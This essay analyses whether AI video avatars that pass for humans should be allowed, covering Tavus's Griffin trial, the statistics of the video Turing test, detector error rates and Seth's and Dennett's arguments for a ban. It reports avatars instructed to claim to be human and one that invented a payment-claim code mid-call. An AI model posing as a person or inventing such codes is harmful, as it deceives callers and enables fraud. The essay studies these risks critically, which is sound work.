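# Should AI avatars that cannot be told from real people on video be permitted?

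## What an interactive avatar is and what "indistinguishable" means

An interactive avatar is an AI-generated human figure that sees, hears and answers a person live on a video call. *Griffin* (Tavus, 1 October 2026) presents an avatar model of the same name and reports that 48% of the people who spent a minute on a call with it thought they had talked to a human. Six days later, in *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (Nautilus), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that nobody should be permitted to send such "fake people" out into the world, and cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 2023 case against "counterfeit people".

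Live avatars grew out of recorded video. Tavus, a San Francisco company, began in 2020 with software that took a salesperson's recorded video and swapped in each customer's name and company. This history comes from Sina's *首个通过“视频图灵测试”的模型来了* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Tavus's Griffin model based largely on the company's own documents. By March 2024 Tavus could build a likeness of a person from two minutes of footage, and it then moved on to live conversation. More than 150,000 developers and businesses now use its platform, mainly for job interviews, sales, training and customer service. Griffin is not yet on that platform, but a small group of testers has a preview version, Griffin-Lite.

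An interactive avatar may be a replica or an invented person. A replica is made to look and sound like a particular real person, living or dead, while an invented person has a human appearance that belongs to no real individual. Tavus offers both. Its *Introducing the World's Fastest Conversational Video Interface for Developers* uses "digital twins" for copies of executives, professors or celebrities, and "AI agents" for invented support staff and sales assistants. The technology is much the same for both. Griffin needs one reference photograph and about ten seconds of speech, whether the photograph shows a real woman or a face from an image generator. An avatar with a hired actor's face and a made-up name still counts as a replica, because the face belongs to a real person.

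### How a live avatar works

Most live avatars run several models in sequence, an arrangement engineers call a cascade. When a caller says "I'm fine" in a flat voice while looking away, a speech recogniser transcribes the words and a language model writes an answer from the transcript. A speech synthesiser then turns the answer into audio, and a face model moves the lips and eyebrows of a portrait to match.

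Each handoff adds delay and loses information. Transcription drops the caller's flat voice and averted eyes, so the language model receives the same two words it would have received from a cheerful caller. The speech synthesiser receives a sentence with little or no indication of how a person would say it. The face model receives only the avatar's own speech, so while the caller is talking, the avatar's face either freezes or moves at random.

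A relay also has to estimate when the caller has finished speaking. Most commercial systems wait for a silence of a set length. Tavus' *Interactive Avatars* explains that with a short wait the avatar interrupts people who have paused to think, while a long wait leaves an awkward gap in every exchange. A human listener would look at the speaker's face. *VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shifted gaze and a raised head, which can show that someone who has gone quiet is still thinking.

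That team, mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, measured how far a relay falls short of a real person. They took 237 clips from real two-person video calls, streamed one side to an AI system, and had a language model score the response from 0 to 5. Two commercial face models, each running on top of the same Google speech model, came fairly close to the real human on fluency (3.48 and 3.43 against 4.42). On whether nods, smiles and similar signals were fitting and well timed, they scored 1.71 and 1.13 against 3.18. A score of only 3.18 for real people suggests that the automatic judge is harsh or noisy on this item, but that can't explain so wide a gap. The two models' median response times were 2.8 and 3.5 seconds, against 0.9 for the humans.

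Mazumdar and colleagues blame the architecture and call such systems fundamentally limited. They are right about faces that follow audio alone, but not about every relay, because a designer can add a face model that moves independently while the caller speaks. Tavus' *Phoenix-4*, a face model older than Griffin, already generated such listening behaviour.

Newer systems differ mainly in that their components no longer pass transcripts to each other. Tavus advertises Griffin as one model rather than "a chain of systems taking turns". The more detailed description in Sina shows two large components running in parallel, so "one system" is more accurate than "one model".

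The first component takes in the caller's audio and video together. Several times in an ordinary conversational turn, at intervals of less than a second, it reassesses the conversation and chooses whether to speak, keep listening, yield the turn, murmur agreement or stay quiet. It outputs a stream of control signals for what the avatar says and its timing, tone, posture, facial expression and gestures.

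The second component turns those signals into sound and picture. It produces the voice in packets as short as 10 milliseconds, and the video, at 720p and 25 frames a second, in blocks of eight frames, or 320 milliseconds. The video shows the body and the background as well as the face. Because listening and rendering run at the same time, the avatar can smile halfway through the caller's sentence or talk over it. Engineers call this full-duplex, after telephone lines that carry both voices at once.

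Generating live video has two difficulties that generating a finished clip does not. An ordinary video generator works on a whole clip together, so early frames can take account of later ones, but on a call the later part has not happened yet. Each new block of video must therefore build on the blocks before it, so a flaw in one carries into the next, and the picture can drift. *Voice agents with Realtime Video* (Primas, 2026) includes a clip that deteriorates this way. Primas is chief technology officer of LemonSlice, whose stated aim is an avatar "indistinguishable from a human on a video call", and says its engineers have drift under control, with one avatar running for eight hours without a reset. Tavus trains its Griffin model against drift in stages, and in the last stage the model trains on its own imperfect output.

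Tavus reports that Griffin has an average delay of 0.43 seconds from audio input to video output, which is a measure of processing speed. Griffin-Lite's median response time on the NVIDIA clips was about 1.9 seconds, roughly twice the human figure, and is closer to the delay a caller would notice.

The Next Web's *Why the next leap in AI video is teaching avatars to see* (2026) grades avatars by how much of the caller they perceive. A Level 1 avatar talks, driven by its own audio, with no awareness of the caller. A Level 2 avatar also listens, so it can nod or say "mhm" while the caller speaks. A Level 3 avatar also sees, so it stops talking if the caller stands up and walks off. The article put almost every avatar on the market in July 2026 at Level 1. The scale is a useful trade convention, not a standard, and the article closes with praise for Synthesia, an avatar company.

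Griffin belongs at Level 3. In one of the company's demonstrations, the avatar watches a man solder a computer motherboard, stays quiet while he works, and speaks when the next step is due. In another, it plays Simon Says and copies a gesture only when the caller has spoken the command.

An avatar's level on the scale is separate from whether it uses a relay or a unified design. *JAVIS* (2026) generates speech and facial motion jointly and cuts the initial delay about 200-fold compared with a strong relay, but it is at Level 1 because its listening behaviour is still future work. *Beyond Monologue* (2026) and *AVTR-1* (2026) are at Level 2 because their faces react to the caller's voice. *AVTR-1* is also openly released and runs in real time on consumer graphics cards, so a listening avatar no longer requires a company's servers.

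Each step up the scale leaves a suspicious caller with one fewer test. If an avatar only talks, anyone can expose it by speaking to it for a while and watching whether its face responds. If it also listens, the caller needs a visual test, such as holding up an object. If it can see as well, the caller can only look for subtler errors in timing, knowledge and physical detail.

### Turing's game, with a camera

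The "video Turing test" that Tavus says Griffin passed takes its name from a parlour game that Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?". An interrogator in a separate room exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

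So the standard was comparative from the start, since the machine had to match the human players' record. Turing also forecast that by the end of the century, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of picking correctly after five minutes of questioning. KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game* lists this forecast among the main points of his paper.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* bars the interrogator from seeing, touching or hearing the players, because Turing saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by "dressing it up in such artificial flesh". A video version of Turing's test would also measure whether the machine looks and sounds human. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the machine is asked to add two five-digit numbers, pauses for about thirty seconds and gives an answer that is wrong by a hundred. In typed text, the delay and the mistake both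 look human. On video, a face that stayed motionless for thirty seconds would give the machine away, so the avatar would need to look as if it were doing the sum.

Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen have now run the typed game under something like Turing's rules. Nearly 500 people each chatted with a human and a language model side by side, knowing that one of the two was an AI. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character, and 36% of the time without those instructions. Bergen thinks the test now measures "humanlikeness" more than intelligence, which is surely even truer when a face and a voice are involved.

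Unlike the typed study, Tavus's test gave each participant one partner instead of two. Participants expected to be talking to another participant and were not trying to detect an AI. The company's 48% and the typed study's 73% are both "pass rates", the share of people who judged the AI to be human, but they measure different things, so neither can substitute for the other.

### Indistinguishable to whom

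It makes little sense, then, to call an avatar indistinguishable without further detail. The claim needs a judge, a length of time, a channel (a phone screen, a large monitor, a poor connection) and a level of suspicion. Fix those four and let *p*(avatar) be the avatar's pass rate. Let *p*(human) be the share of real people whom the same sort of judges, under the same conditions, judge to be human. The avatar is indistinguishable under those conditions when

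*p*(avatar) ≈ *p*(human).

When the judge must choose between one human and one machine, the equivalent mark is 50%, which is what guessing would give.

Tavus did not measure how often people accept a real human as real. As Sina points out, the trial had no comparison group who talked to a real person. If strangers on a one-minute call accept a real human 95% of the time, Griffin's 48% is about half the human rate. If the questionnaire makes people so doubtful that they accept a real human only 55% of the time, Griffin's rate is close to a human's. Seth's essay takes the company's claim to mean that people cannot tell Griffin from a real person, which the trial does not show.

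Each of the four conditions can change the result. The university's undergraduates were slightly better judges in the typed game than online recruits, possibly because they could quiz their partners about campus life. A longer call gives the avatar more chances to slip, although the typed result also held up in a fifteen-minute version. A small or blurry picture hides faults in skin and hair. Suspicion may matter most, because it determines whether the judge looks for faults at all. Tavus waited until the very end of its questionnaire to ask whether the other party might not have been real, presumably because asking earlier would have planted the idea.

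Suppose a customer in a hurry video-calls a parcel company's help line to change a delivery address, and an avatar answers. The call lasts forty seconds, and the customer glances at the screen twice. When a reply takes two seconds instead of one, the customer assumes the connection is slow. If asked afterwards, the customer would say the agent was a person, and might be puzzled by the question.

The next caller has read about Griffin and has been cheated before. The caller stays silent for fifteen seconds to see what the agent's face does, then asks the agent to stand up and turn round, pass a hand slowly in front of the mouth, and say what the weather is like outside. This caller treats the same two-second delay as evidence that the agent is an avatar.

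In a hypothetical example, hurried customers might judge the avatar to be human 96% of the time and real agents 98%, which would make the avatar indistinguishable for all practical purposes. Wary customers might judge the same avatar to be human 15% of the time and real agents 90%. When someone says that an avatar "passes", or that it doesn't, it is therefore worth asking which setting they have in mind.

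Whether an avatar deceives a judge also depends on what the judge already knows. LemonSlice's avatar of Theodore Roosevelt answers visitors in a replica of the Oval Office at his presidential library. Primas does not claim that the avatar would pass a video Turing test, but it could be flawless and still deceive hardly anyone, because visitors know that Roosevelt is dead.

### Four properties that often get run together

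People arguing about avatars often conflate four complaints. An avatar is realistic when its picture and sound resemble a recording of a person. It is indistinguishable when judges, under stated conditions, take it for human about as often as they do real people. It is undisclosed when nobody has told the person on the call that it is an AI. It is an impersonation when it poses as a particular real person.

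Realism is a property of the image. Indistinguishability depends on whether a judge who encounters the avatar can tell it from a real person. Disclosure depends on what the operator tells people, and impersonation depends on whose identity the avatar claims. Four cases show how these four things differ, though some of the cases fall outside the strict definition of an interactive avatar.

| Case | Realistic? | Indistinguishable? | Undisclosed? | Impersonating a real individual? |
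|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital double of an actor in a film, with a label | Yes | Often, within the shot | No | No |
| Cartoon with no label that claims a human operator | No | Possibly, as to who is talking | Yes | Only if it names a real operator |
| Photorealistic avatar that identifies itself as an AI | Yes | Only to people who miss or forget the notice | No | No |
| Live person speaking through an avatar | Either | A human is in fact talking | Sometimes, as to the face | Possibly |

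The film double is such a good replica that the audience may not know which shots are synthetic. But they know from the label that some are, and nobody is talking with the figure on the screen. Even an indistinguishable replica can be harmless when viewers know it is being used and aren't basing a decision on it.

With a cartoon avatar, the deception is about who or what is behind it. No one mistakes a drawing for a face, but plenty of real people appear online behind drawn characters, so a caller may well believe that a human is controlling this one. The fair comparison is with humans who use the same cartoon, and callers might find it very hard to tell the AI from them. A definition of the problem based on photorealism would miss this case. The case is realistic because LemonSlice's product builds a live avatar from any single image, whether a photograph or a cartoon.

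A photorealistic avatar can tell people that it is an avatar and still look indistinguishable from a real person. Someone who joins the call late and misses the notice, or forgets it twenty minutes into an absorbing conversation, has to judge by what they see and hear. How well the notice works therefore depends on how long it lasts and whether people keep it in mind.

When a live person controls an avatar, a caller who concludes "this is a human" is right about the speaker and wrong only about the face. If the face is a neutral stand-in, used for privacy or because of a disfigurement, the mistake does the caller little harm. But if the face is a copy of the caller's sister, the deception is about as bad as an avatar can produce, even if no language model is involved.

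## How well people and software can tell current avatars from humans

For its trial of Griffin, Tavus recruited 54 people in the United States and Europe through an independent research platform. It told them they would talk for one minute with another participant about their plans and expectations for the year, and did not mention AI. They were in fact talking to Griffin-Lite, which generated a woman's face, voice and answers live. The Russian news site SecurityLab describes the procedure in *ИИ научился притворяться человеком настолько хорошо, что за минуту обманул почти каждого второго* (2026).

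After the call, participants recounted what their partner had said and rated how natural and smooth the conversation was, how much they trusted the partner and whether they felt listened to. Tavus waited until after these questions to ask whether they had thought the partner might be an AI. Of the 54 participants, 26 took Griffin-Lite for a human and 28 for an AI. Those who answered "human" were on average 79% sure and those who answered "AI" were 81% sure, so a caller's confidence is almost no guide to whether they are right.

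Participants who grew suspicious during the call usually did so within the first 20 seconds, but more than half never considered during the call that they might be talking to an AI. That is at least 28 of the 54 participants, and only 26 judged Griffin-Lite to be human, so at least two must have decided it was an AI only when the questionnaire raised the idea. Ordinary calls aren't followed by a questionnaire, so the share who never suspected an AI during the call, which is slightly higher than 48%, may be a better guide to how often an avatar would fool callers who have no reason to be suspicious.

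With only 54 people, the result could be far off by chance. The standard error of a proportion is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here √(0.48 × 0.52/54), or about 0.068. The 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, so the trial is compatible with an avatar that fools anywhere from about 35% to 61% of such callers. This interval accounts only for sampling error, not for differences between paid online recruits and the people who answer a bank's video line.

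The improvement over Tavus's previous system is much too large to be due to chance. In the same kind of test, with the same questions, that system passed with 1 of 41 people (2.4%, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 13%). This is the trial's most secure result because it doesn't depend on any assumption about how often people accept real humans.

### Why 50% is the wrong bar

Tavus considers 48% a passing score on the video Turing test. Zhang (2026) explains in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that an AI passes if a considerable proportion of people mistake it for a human within a short time. This definition sets no threshold, so readers naturally assume 50%, the score expected from guessing.

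Fifty percent is the right benchmark only when a judge chooses between one human and one machine. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used this design in a typed game. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they picked the real person only 27% of the time. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from an even split, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

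Tavus gave each judge a single partner, so guessing no longer fixes the mark. A judge who trusts everybody will call every avatar human, and a judge who trusts nobody will call none of them human. The pass rates are 100% and 0%, and neither judge can tell people from machines at all. What matters is the difference between the avatar's pass rate and the rate for real people. Suppose half of a judge's partners are real. The judge is right about a real person with probability *p*(human) and right about an avatar with probability 1 − *p*(avatar), so the judge's overall accuracy is

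½ × (1 + *p*(human) − *p*(avatar)).

If the two rates are equal, accuracy is 50%, whatever the rates are.

Jones and Bergen used the one-partner design in an earlier text-based study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). Participants chatted for five minutes with either a human or a program. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. By the formula, a judge facing equal numbers of each would be right about 57% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

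How often listeners judge real people to be human also varies with the setting. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), people listened to recorded conversations and decided whether one of the speakers was a machine. They judged real speakers to be human 87% of the time in English but only 70% in Chinese. Li and colleagues treat any score above 50% as evidence that listeners cannot tell the difference. On their English recordings, a system could score 55% and still be 32 points below real people.

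If real people would have scored 67% in Tavus's trial, a judge could tell them from Griffin-Lite with about 60% accuracy. If they would have scored 87%, accuracy rises to about 70%. The 87% figure seems the better guess, because Jones and Bergen's judges knew they might be talking to a machine, while Tavus had told its participants to expect a person. More than half of Tavus's participants had no suspicions even about the avatar, and a real stranger would presumably have aroused less suspicion. If 87% is right, Griffin-Lite convinced people a little over half as often as a human would have.

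A human comparison group of the same size would have been too small to show how closely Griffin-Lite matches real people. If 36 of 54 people (67%) had accepted a real partner as human, the gap to Griffin-Lite would be 19 points, with a 95% interval from about zero to 37. A trial needs roughly 190 judges in each group to show that an avatar comes within ten points of real people, and about 770 in each to show that it comes within five. These are ordinary sizes for online experiments, and a company with Tavus's resources could run one in a few days.

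### Earlier avatars and what gave them away

*The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026), published four months before Griffin appeared, is a larger study of the avatars then on sale. The team, from Berkeley and Stanford, paid 200 people aged 19 to 75 to join a video call of about ten minutes. Each person spoke to a stock avatar from either Tavus or HeyGen, another avatar company, with a randomly chosen combination of voice and language model. Some pairs chatted, while others held an interview for a teaching job, planned a birthday party or made up a story one sentence at a time. The team instructed every avatar to present itself as human and did not warn the participants.

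After the call, the team revealed that the partner had been an AI and asked how long each person had taken to realise it. Of the 200 people, 80.5% said less than ten seconds, 13% said ten to thirty seconds, and 1% had never realised.

Those answers are less reliable than they look because participants gave them after learning the truth. People who have just learned the truth tend to remember having known it all along, and the wording of the question ("how long did it take you to realize") encourages this. One participant ticked "over 5 minutes" but then wrote that the movement of the mouth and face had been a giveaway from the beginning. The 1% is best read as a minimum for the share who were fooled.

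The 80.5% figure may not be far off, though. Tavus asked its own participants about the previous system without first telling them the answer, and 2.4% took it for human. Academics and a company with an interest in a good result used different procedures, and both found that avatars before Griffin fooled almost nobody. Hindsight therefore probably doesn't explain most of the 80.5%. The agreement also makes the jump to 48% more credible, since Tavus did not get it by testing against an artificially weak predecessor.

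Participants in the Berkeley and Stanford study also described the signs they had used to spot avatars. They cited unnatural movement most often, in 18% of responses, followed by the tone and pattern of the voice (16.1%) and odd facial expressions (11.3%). Others noticed a face that was too perfect, lips out of step with the words, delayed replies or a bobbing head. The avatars took 3.79 seconds on average to answer, while the usual gap between speakers in English is about a quarter of a second. They also spoke 46% more words than the humans in the same speaking time, because they never hesitated or said "um".

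Most of these faults are in timing and movement, where Griffin's continuous listening and simultaneous rendering should help most. Picture quality was less of a problem. When the team asked people to rate the avatars' appearance, voice and conversation, the most common answer for all three was "quite realistic", even though the same people said they had usually recognised the avatar within seconds.

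### Voices and recorded video

Li and colleagues tested whether people can tell AI from humans by voice alone, as on a phone call. They used nine voice systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In a studio, they recorded 28 volunteers talking with the systems, often after telling a system to play a human role, such as a friend just back from Europe. Then 397 people played an online game in which they heard a conversation, typically 20 to 60 seconds long, and judged whether the second speaker was human. Across 2,968 judgements, the systems were judged human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system.

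The editing of the recordings probably made the voice systems sound more human. Li and colleagues evened out the pauses, which removed the delay that exposes many voice systems. They also discarded conversations in which a system revealed that it was a machine, and left out many human conversations in which the speakers interrupted each other. The systems still scored at least 39 points below real speakers. But Li and colleagues finished collecting judgements by mid-September 2025, so the result applies to voice systems at least a year older than Griffin.

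Raters gave the systems nearly human marks for logic and for remembering what had been said, but marked them down for mechanical rhythm, weak or misplaced stress, and missing breaths and fillers. Li and colleagues also used speech synthesisers to make fully scripted conversations, which passed as human more often than most of the live systems, though less often than real people. It is evidently easier to produce a synthetic voice that reads good lines than one that responds well. In Jones and Bergen's study of typed conversations, style and social manner similarly counted for more than signs of intelligence.

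In the voice test, the only one with results by age, younger listeners were more accurate than older ones, while gender and education made little difference. The listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, and the least familiar 64.2%. Li and colleagues suspect that younger listeners did better because they deal with AI more often. If so, training might narrow the age gap.

Most of the alarm about Griffin involves older people. *Tavus call bot sparks AI scam, psychosis fears* (Lyon, 2026) reports that the technology journalist Kevin Roose called it a machine for tricking old people out of their bank passwords. Lyon notes that Tavus did not publish its participants' demographics, so Griffin-Lite's 48% pass rate cannot be split by age. Barrington and colleagues did include people in their seventies, but the average age was just under 40, and people who earn money from online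 studies are likely to be at ease with video calls. If the pattern in voices carries over to faces, the pass rate among people over 70 would be higher than 48%, but this extrapolates from a modest age effect in one study.

Recorded avatar video is easier to generate than live video because the software has more time and doesn't have to handle interruptions. *Avatar V* (HeyGen Research, 2026) describes a system that learns a person's appearance and habits of movement from a short video and generates new 1080p clips of them. In HeyGen's own evaluation, the system beat leading rival generators according to both human judges and automatic measures. Because this result only compares generators with each other, it does not show how often a viewer would mistake a generated clip for a real recording.

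The designs differ so much that the pass rates mean little without the conditions beside them.

| Test | What the judges did | Real people taken for human | Machine taken for human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavus, Griffin-Lite | One-minute live video call, expecting a person | Not measured | 48% |
| Tavus, previous system | Same procedure | Not measured | 2.4% |
| Barrington and colleagues, stock avatars | Ten-minute live video call, asked after learning the truth | Not measured | 1% (never realised) |
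| Li and colleagues, nine voice systems | Listened to short recordings | 87% English, 70% Chinese | 7% to 31% |
| *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* | Five-minute typed chat with one partner | 67% | 54% |
| Jones and Bergen, GPT-4.5 in character | Five-minute typed chats with two partners at once | 27% | 73% |

### Automated judges and detectors

Software enters this field in two roles. It can grade how humanlike an avatar's behaviour is, or it can try to catch the avatar.

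The best-known grader is VideoFDB, an NVIDIA benchmark in which a language model scores responses to real video calls. Griffin-Lite leads it. SecurityLab reports that Griffin-Lite scored 3.83 out of five for its own reactions, compared with 3.92 for the real people in the clips, and 3.73 for perceiving what the other person was doing, compared with 4.20 for the real people. Tavus says Griffin-Lite is 37% ahead of the next best AI at reacting in the moment.

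The gap of 0.09 on a five-point scale is small, but Mazumdar and colleagues did not design the benchmark to test whether people can tell avatars from humans. The avatar responds to a recording of one side of a past conversation, so the recorded person cannot react to a strange reply, ask a follow-up question or wave a hand to see what happens. Real callers can do all of these, and 28 of Tavus's 54 callers decided that Griffin-Lite was an AI.

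Language models are also poor at the simpler task of telling whether a speaker is human. Li and colleagues tested nine off-the-shelf AI models on their recordings, and none could do it reliably. The team did better by training a model to rate each conversation on 18 aspects of human likeness, such as rhythm and emotional expression, and feeding the ratings into a simple classifier. The classifier can also show which aspects led to its verdict, which would matter to anyone who had to justify the verdict to a caller.

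The main evidence on dedicated detectors comes from Barrington and colleagues, who ran existing tools on the separate audio, video and transcript of each speaker in their calls. They report equal error rates. A detector's equal error rate is its error rate at the sensitivity setting where the share of avatars it misses equals the share of real people it wrongly flags. A perfect detector scores 0% and random guessing scores 50%.

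On the HeyGen avatars, the best text detector had an equal error rate of 8%, the best audio detector 23% and the best video detector 33%. On the Tavus avatars, the same text detector's error rate nearly tripled to 23%, and the audio detector's rose to 26%. The video detector's rose to 72%, which is worse than chance, because it tended to score real people as more artificial than the avatars. Tavus's avatars spoke in shorter turns and ran on different language models from HeyGen's, which may explain why the text detector did worse. Almost every human had recognized both companies' avatars as artificial.

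In practice the detectors would do worse than those rates suggest, because someone first has to find the right sensitivity setting. One audio tool had some ability to rank HeyGen's avatars as more suspicious than real people, but at its default setting its accuracy was 50% and its F1 score (a measure that balances missed fakes against false alarms) was 0.33. A detector that gave every clip the same label would get the same figures.

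Even a detector with the 8% error rate would be hard to use on ordinary calls. Suppose a company screens 10,000 calls and one in a hundred comes from an avatar. The detector would catch 92 of the 100 avatars but also flag 792 of the 9,900 real people, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. At an error rate of 23%, 97 in 100 would be false. Such a tool could help an investigator who already has grounds for suspicion, but an alarm alone would not be enough reason to cut someone off.

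The text detector analyzes wording, so it responds to prose that sounds like a language model, whoever is speaking. It could flag a real agent reading answers from a screen, and it would miss a human fraudster speaking through a synthetic face. It also needs enough words to analyze, and the avatars in the study spoke nearly 1,000 each, while an avatar on a one-minute call might speak 80.

### Longer calls and suspicious callers

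There is good evidence that a current avatar can convince about half of callers that it is human when they expect a person and the call is with a stranger, lasts about a minute, and covers an undemanding subject. Real people would probably convince more callers, but nobody has measured how many more.

In the trial of Griffin-Lite, suspicion usually came within 20 seconds. But the calls lasted only a minute, so the trial cannot show whether people who were still fooled at the end would have noticed later. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, 3% took more than five minutes to realise they were talking to an avatar. The longer calls also exposed faults that a one-minute call would have hidden. The avatars could say they were leaving but could not hang up, so the goodbyes dragged on. Two switched language in the middle of a conversation, one to Spanish and one to German. Another told its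 partner not to hang up and invented a code for claiming payment.

Small risks of this kind add up. If one in ten of the callers still fooled by Griffin-Lite caught on in each further minute, the share fooled would fall from 48% to about 19% by the tenth minute. That rate is only illustrative, and the true one could be far lower. The result of the typed test held up over fifteen minutes, so long conversations do not necessarily expose a language model. It is still unclear whether the face and voice hold up as well as the words.

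No published trial has tested Griffin on suspicious callers either. I would expect its pass rate to fall well below 48%, since about half of the callers saw through it without any warning. But in typed conversations, Jones and Bergen's interrogators were looking for a machine and still picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. Clever questions alone are therefore a weak defence, and a caller who wants to expose an avatar should test its body and timing instead.

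In the GPT-4 study, which used typed conversations, judges who were watching for machines mistook a third of the real people they talked to for machines. A bank's customers or a company's recruiters who were as wary on video would catch more avatars, but they would also accuse many real people of being avatars.

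## The argument for forbidding counterfeit people

Anil Seth's essay in Nautilus describes a society in which everyone has to be wary of the people they meet on a screen. Seth thinks products like Griffin may do more damage than social media has. He predicts that scammers will take people's savings, mental illness will "explode", lonely people will be easy to exploit, and the public will get worse at telling reality from fantasy.

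Seth traces the worry to a New York conference on technology and storytelling in about 2018. A company there proposed filming long interviews with the last Holocaust survivors, so that German schoolchildren could keep asking them questions and hearing the matching clip. Seth liked the idea. The company then proposed generating answers to questions that no clip covered, and also suggested avatars of dead parents and children. Seth objects that nobody could know whether a generated answer is what the survivor would have said, and that an avatar of a dead daughter could stop her parents from grieving.

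These examples have little to do with whether people can tell an avatar from a human. The schoolchildren and the parents, like visitors to the Roosevelt avatar, know that the person has died. Even a crude likeness could put words in a dead person's mouth or interfere with grief. Such cases call for rules about replicas, and the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have proposed a minimal test for when replicas are permissible. They think the risks of copying real people are significant and hard to mitigate, as Danaher explains in *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

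The case against Griffin comes from the rest of Seth's essay. Seth accepts that some humanlike behaviour in AI may be unavoidable and even helpful, but cannot think of any legitimate situation that calls for an avatar people can't tell from a person. Scammers will profit, especially from older people. Seth sees the deeper harm as the loss of trust. AI-generated posts already appear alongside human ones on platforms such as X, and if readers can no longer tell whether a mind is behind the words, they may stop trusting anything and leave. Seth writes that "it could be game over" once audio and video are added.

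Others had reached similar conclusions earlier. The law professor Frank Pasquale proposed four rules for people who build robots, the second of which is that AI "should not counterfeit humanity". In *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from his 2020 book, he wrote that hospitals, schools and police stations have little to gain and much to lose from putting software into humanoid bodies. Current Affairs' *Ban Lifelike AI Immediately* also warns that companies will use confusion between AI and people to demand "AI rights" and so entrench their own power. But Seth builds on Daniel Dennett, who had come closest to saying what a law should contain.

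### Dennett's proposal

Dennett's essay "The Problem With Counterfeit People" appeared in *The Atlantic* on 16 May 2023. Its subtitle, as quoted by De Martin (2023), called making fake people "an immoral act of vandalism". Dennett may have had a personal reason for concern. Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel had trained a chatbot on his writings and asked Dennett experts to tell its answers to philosophical questions from his own. The experts did better than chance, but sometimes mistook its answers for his.

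Dennett opens his essay with forged money, writing that societies have always treated counterfeiting as a very serious crime because it undermines the trust they depend on. AI now lets anybody make counterfeit people, who can pass for real in many online settings. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, a summary on a philosophy news site, quotes him calling them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history".

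Dennett's explanation of the danger starts from the "intentional stance", a habit he had spent decades describing: people make sense of one another by assuming beliefs and desires and predicting behaviour from them. Anything that talks sensibly triggers the habit, and even experts find it almost impossible to resist. Whoever controls the talking machines can therefore hold people's attention and play on their fears, until voters adopt policies that make them even easier to manipulate, or give up and stop paying attention. Dennett thinks democracy would not survive this, because it needs the informed consent of the governed. He adds that these systems, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce.

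Dennett wants the law to forbid creating or "passing along" counterfeit people. He also wants a technical mark modeled on the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on many banknotes that stops photocopiers from copying them. AI companies would build an almost indelible pattern into whatever their systems produce, and makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that interrupts a fake with a warning. Anyone who disabled the mark, or passed along technology without it, would face "horrific penalties".

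Finally, Dennett would make AI companies strictly liable for misuse of their products, and of the products of their products. Victims would not have to prove negligence or bad intent. Strict liability is common for defective goods, such as a car with faulty brakes, but Dennett would take it much further. Carmakers are not liable when a bank robber uses one of their cars to escape, and his rule would hold AI companies responsible for that kind of misuse.

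These proposals don't fit together perfectly, because a ban on every imitation of a person would leave nothing to mark. The natural reading is that Dennett counts only unmarked imitations as counterfeit people, just as a banknote with "specimen" printed across it is not a forgery. On that reading, he would tolerate an avatar that every phone identifies as artificial. Seth objects to avatars that people cannot tell from humans, and a reliable mark would take an avatar out of that class too.

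### The argument in four premises

In *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, published in Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher tries to put Dennett's reasoning into logical form. In one version, forging currency deserves severe punishment because it undermines trust, and making counterfeit people deserves the same because they resemble forged currency. Danaher thinks the comparison with money alone leaves out too much, since Dennett also talks about freedom and democracy. He prefers a version in which the law should forbid whatever risks destroying a foundation of civilisation, such as democracy or freedom, and counterfeit people pose that risk.

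The weak point in that version is the general rule. Many things carry some risk to democracy, including partisan newspapers, campaign donations and social media, and few people would outlaw them all. They ask how big the risk is, what the thing is good for, and whether some lighter rule would do. An argument for prohibition has to answer those questions, and a fuller reconstruction from Seth and Dennett together does so:

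1. Avatars that people cannot tell from humans will greatly help fraud.
2. They will destroy trust in what people say and show online.
3. No legitimate use needs an avatar to be indistinguishable from a person.
4. Milder measures, such as disclosure, marking and better detection, will not prevent these harms.

Therefore nobody should build or release such avatars.

Seth asserts the premises about fraud, trust and legitimate use outright. The fourth premise is implicit in the call for a prohibition, and it needs its own defence because the other three don't rule out a compulsory label. Dennett puts far more weight on trust than on fraud, and he means the trust of citizens more than of customers. He doesn't have to argue separately that counterfeit people have no legitimate use, because his comparison with money implies this: nobody has an honest use for a forged note. He rejects one milder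 measure, detection by the public, because he thinks the damage to trust would be enormous even if people could teach one another reliable ways of exposing fakes. But he has a lot of faith in another, marking.

Either fraud or loss of trust would support a ban if the harm were large enough. The argument also needs both of its other premises, that no legitimate use requires avatars to be indistinguishable from real people and that marking them doesn't work. If some legitimate use does require it, the natural response is to license that use, and if marking works, the natural response is to require marks. A ban would also have to reduce the harms in practice without doing comparable damage, and neither author shows that it would.

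The argument could support a ban on building an avatar, releasing it to others, or using it on someone who doesn't know what it is. Seth would forbid creating fake people and sending them out into the world. In forgery law, passing a counterfeit note means spending it, which is a deceptive use, but Dennett's "passing along" seems to include giving others the technology itself.

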